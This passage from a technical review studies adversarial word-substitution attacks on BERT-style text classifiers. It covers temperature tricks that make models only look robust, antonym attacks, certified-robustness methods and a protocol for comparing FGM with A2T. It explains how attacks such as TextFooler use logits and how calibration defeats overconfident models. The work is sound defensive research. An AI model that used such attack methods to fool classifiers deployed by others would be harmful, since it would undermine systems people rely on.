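An attack can also fail because the classifier's probabilities provide too little information to guide it. TextFooler and similar attacks choose each step by how much the probability of the correct label falls. If that probability hardly changes, their search is close to random.

Raina and colleagues produced this effect without retraining the model. A classifier turns its logits $l_1, \dots, l_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function, to which they add a temperature $T$:

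$$p_c = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature $T$ changes the model's confidence but not its answers, because the order of the logits stays the same. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct label a logit 4 higher than the other, and a word swap reduces the gap to 3. At $T = 1$, the correct label's probability falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, which an attacker can easily see. At $T = 0.1$, the gaps become 40 and 30. Both probabilities are then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the swap seems to have no effect.

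On Rotten Tomatoes, lowering a DeBERTa classifier's temperature raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. Raina and colleagues call this an illusion of robustness, because every text that fooled the model before still fools it. They also compared TextFooler's rankings of the words in each text before and after the change, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29. With two labels and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would not alter the ranking, so rounding is the likely cause.

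Their test for the illusion has three steps:

1. Using labelled texts that the model hasn't trained on, find the temperature at which its probabilities best fit the correct labels.
2. Attack the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model and count how many it classifies correctly.

This calibration worked well on overconfident models but did not fully reveal the vulnerability of models with extremely low confidence, whose probabilities all lie close to 50%. For those models, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful.

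The illusion of robustness can appear even when nobody deliberately changes the temperature. Raina and colleagues found that a model becomes extremely confident when the training program rescales the gradient for the model's parameters to a fixed length at every update. This is likely because the gradient normally shrinks as the loss approaches zero, whereas rescaled updates keep pushing the logits apart. FGM rescales the gradient for the embeddings instead, so it doesn't automatically have this problem.

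Raina and colleagues' remedy is to raise the temperature during training and return it to 1 afterwards. Dividing the logits by 200, for example, brings the probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn logits that are much further apart to achieve a low loss. They suggest that this moves texts further from the decision boundary. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes.

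| Training | Usual attack | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Augmentation with misspelled texts | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| High temperature, rescaled gradients | 56.6% | 26.8% |

Training at a high temperature does make the model more robust, but much less than its score under the usual attack suggests. It appears to gain 38 points over the calibrated score for ordinary training with rescaled gradients, but the gain is only 8 points when both scores are calibrated. The gain also depends on the amount of training data. On AG News with the full training set, raising the temperature to 20 lowered calibrated accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training texts, the same change raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%, which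 suggests that high temperature works partly as a regulariser.

This casts doubt on the scores that put temperature scaling far ahead of PGD and FreeLB in Wang and Lin's benchmark, including temperature scaling's 41.6% on SST-2. Wang and Lin used default attacks and report no calibration step. On Rotten Tomatoes, training BERT at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 35.3%. With calibration, Raina and colleagues found that the same temperature raised accuracy only from 21.0% to 25.9%. Most of the 31-point gain therefore probably does not reflect real robustness.

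PGD and FreeLB pass the test in the table, but their gains were only about two points, so the test could not have removed much. The larger gains on AG News, where PGD raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9%, were measured with uncalibrated attacks. FGM would probably pass too, since it is close to PGD and needs no rescaling of the parameter gradient. Like the augmented model, A2T trains on altered texts with their original labels, though the augmented model trained on misspellings. Raina and colleagues tested neither FGM nor A2T, so these are only expectations.

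The calibrated test matters most for FAT because it trains for 30 epochs, and long training tends to raise confidence. When Raina and colleagues doubled ordinary training from 5 to 10 epochs, calibrated accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.8%. If that holds for longer runs, extra epochs alone would not make a model more robust, but they could make it look more robust in an uncalibrated test. FAT's much lower score under GBDA, a gradient-based attack, is consistent with its measured robustness being inflated in this way but doesn't prove it.

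Calibration requires the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them, so an attacker who sees only "100%" can't use it. Reusing texts that had fooled an ordinary model was less effective. DDi-AT, an overconfident variant of PGD training, classified 52.5% of those texts correctly, compared with 18.4% after a calibrated TextFooler attack. Extreme confidence can obstruct some real attackers, but it offers little protection if they obtain the logits.

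### Replacements that change the true label

Substitutions that change a text's meaning, as some did in Garg and Ramakrishnan's human checks, make a classifier look less robust than it is. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) cites two earlier human evaluations in which synonym attacks mostly preserved meaning and label, but it also notes exceptions, such as changing "the whole race of human kind" to "the whole competition of human kind".

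Substitutions that change the correct label limit the accuracy a good classifier can reach under attack, even if they are rare. If a tenth of the reviews have at least one permitted variant that readers would label differently, a thorough attack will find those variants and count them as successes. A classifier that always agrees with human readers would then have at most 90% accuracy under attack, and any model that scored higher would be keeping the original label on some variants that readers would label differently.

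A model that consistently ignored every permitted swap would end up treating words with opposite meanings as the same. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* tried putting every pair of neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings into the same group. Because neighbours form chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

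Chen and colleagues tested whether defences against synonym swaps make models too insensitive. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer when it should change it. It might turn "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" into a question about the "sameness" of the two. They used MNLI and QQP, a set of question pairs that the model must label as duplicates or not. These are the attack success rates on BERT, where lower is better in every column:

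| Training | MNLI, antonyms | MNLI, synonyms | QQP, antonyms | QQP, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| A2T | 56.5% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 14.7% |
| SAFER | 63.3% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| Balanced | 34.3% | 25.7% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

SAFER, which trains on random synonyms, gave the best protection from synonym swaps but made BERT more vulnerable to antonym swaps. RoBERTa showed the same trade-off, with the antonym attack's success rate on MNLI rising from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that A2T shares this weakness. A2T lowered the antonym attack's success rate on BERT for both datasets and raised it by one or two points on RoBERTa. Each A2T figure also appears to come from a single run.

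The difference may come partly from the synonym lists. Chen and colleagues built SAFER's list from neighbours in GloVe embeddings, which often place opposites close together, so the model may have trained on some antonyms as if they were synonyms. A2T uses counter-fitted embeddings and filters its substitutes more strictly. The success rates also include some mistakes by the attack, because replacing a word with its opposite can change the correct answer.

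Balanced adversarial training adds a loss term that pulls the model's representation of a text towards that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from that of a version with an antonym. This greatly reduced antonym errors, but A2T still protected BERT slightly better from synonym swaps. Chen and colleagues did not test FGM. In the original FGM experiments, the embeddings of "good" and "bad" moved further apart, which is some reason to hope that FGM doesn't make a model insensitive to antonyms.

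### Certified robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly in every permitted version. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that no permitted combination of swaps can change the model's answer.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) obtains the proof by following ranges of values through the network. For each word, it takes the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate across the word's synonym set, which gives a box containing all the synonyms. It then computes the range of each layer's outputs from the ranges of the previous layer. If the model predicts the correct label even in the worst case within the final ranges, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. In the one-word classifier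 with weights $(3, 4)$, suppose that the word at $(0.5, 0.25)$ has one synonym, at $(0.2, 0.4)$. The lowest logit anywhere in the box is $3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.25 = 1.6$, so the label is certain to be positive. Adding a synonym at $(-0.4, 0.7)$ enlarges the box and lowers the minimum logit to $3 \times (-0.4) + 4 \times 0.25 = -0.2$. The proof now fails because this minimum occurs at $(-0.4, 0.25)$, a corner of the box that matches no word, even though the new synonym's own logit is 1.6 and the model classifies all three words as positive.

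Training can make the bounds tighter by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* compared both bounds for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random synonym augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
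| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The IBP-trained model's robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, while the augmented model's could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. However, IBP training reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and the certificate covers only a fixed list of up to eight neighbours per word. It doesn't apply to BERT-Attack's substitutes or to inserted words.

IBP is of little use for the models that researchers usually propose FGM and A2T for. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP's intervals grow exponentially with a network's depth and become too loose to use on BERT. The paper's method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews.

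More recent figures are less dependable. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, but that number appears in their results as accuracy under the PSO attack, and they list only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack as measures. GBM does rest on a valid bound. If $M_{ij}$ is the largest possible size of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, a shift $\delta$ can change that output by at most

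$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

A certificate would require calculating this for the permitted swaps in each test text and comparing the result with the correct label's lead.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend GBM by also bounding second derivatives. They claim 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points more than GBM. That implies a certified accuracy of 67.3% for GBM, which again matches its accuracy under the PSO attack. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and none of the models that Bouri and Saoud tested on that dataset in 2025 exceeded 75% on unaltered texts. The new formula also adds a non-negative term to the GBM bound, so with the same $M$ it gives a weaker guarantee. Penalising second derivatives may still help training, but the 90.7% should not be treated as certified accuracy.

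Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with any model. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, and a large enough majority guarantees that a limited number of swaps can't overturn the result. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts this to large language models by removing irrelevant words, generating synonym variants, grouping them by meaning and calculating the guarantee from the vote. Smoothing could provide a lower bound on robustness for a BERT trained with FGM or A2T, but the bound would apply to the voting system, not to the model on its own.

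For short texts with few permitted variants, researchers can check every variant. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) did this and found weaknesses in adversarially trained models. Exhaustive checking gives the exact robust accuracy for the chosen synonym sets, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of a search.

### A protocol for comparing FGM with A2T

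A fair test could run as follows:

1. **Train matched models.** Fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, AG News and SST-2 with FGM, A2T and no defence, using at least five random seeds. Give FGM a separate budget for each text and include the loss on the original. Add controls that use random embedding noise, random synonyms and ordinary training for as long as the slowest defence.
2. **Tune both defences equally.** Allow the same number of trials for FGM's $\epsilon$ and A2T's share of altered texts, and choose the settings with an attack that plays no part in the final test.
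3. **Attack every finished model afresh.** Use the same 1,000 texts and software version throughout, and take substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet and a masked language model. Count a text as robust only if every attack fails.
4. **Vary the limits one at a time.** Test several similarity thresholds, caps on changed words and candidate counts, and raise the query budget until accuracy stops falling.
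5. **Calibrate each model and attack it again.** Search for the most damaging temperature as well, and report the lowest accuracy.
6. **Check short texts exhaustively.** On SST-2, use synonym sets small enough to test every combination.
7. **Ask people to label the successful attacks.** They should not know the original label or the defence. Report accuracy with and without the texts whose label they change, and run an antonym attack on sentence pairs to look for excessive insensitivity.
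8. **Publish the costs with the scores.** Give clean accuracy, training time and the variation between seeds, and compare the defences text by text, since differences of three points between separate samples of 1,000 can easily be chance.
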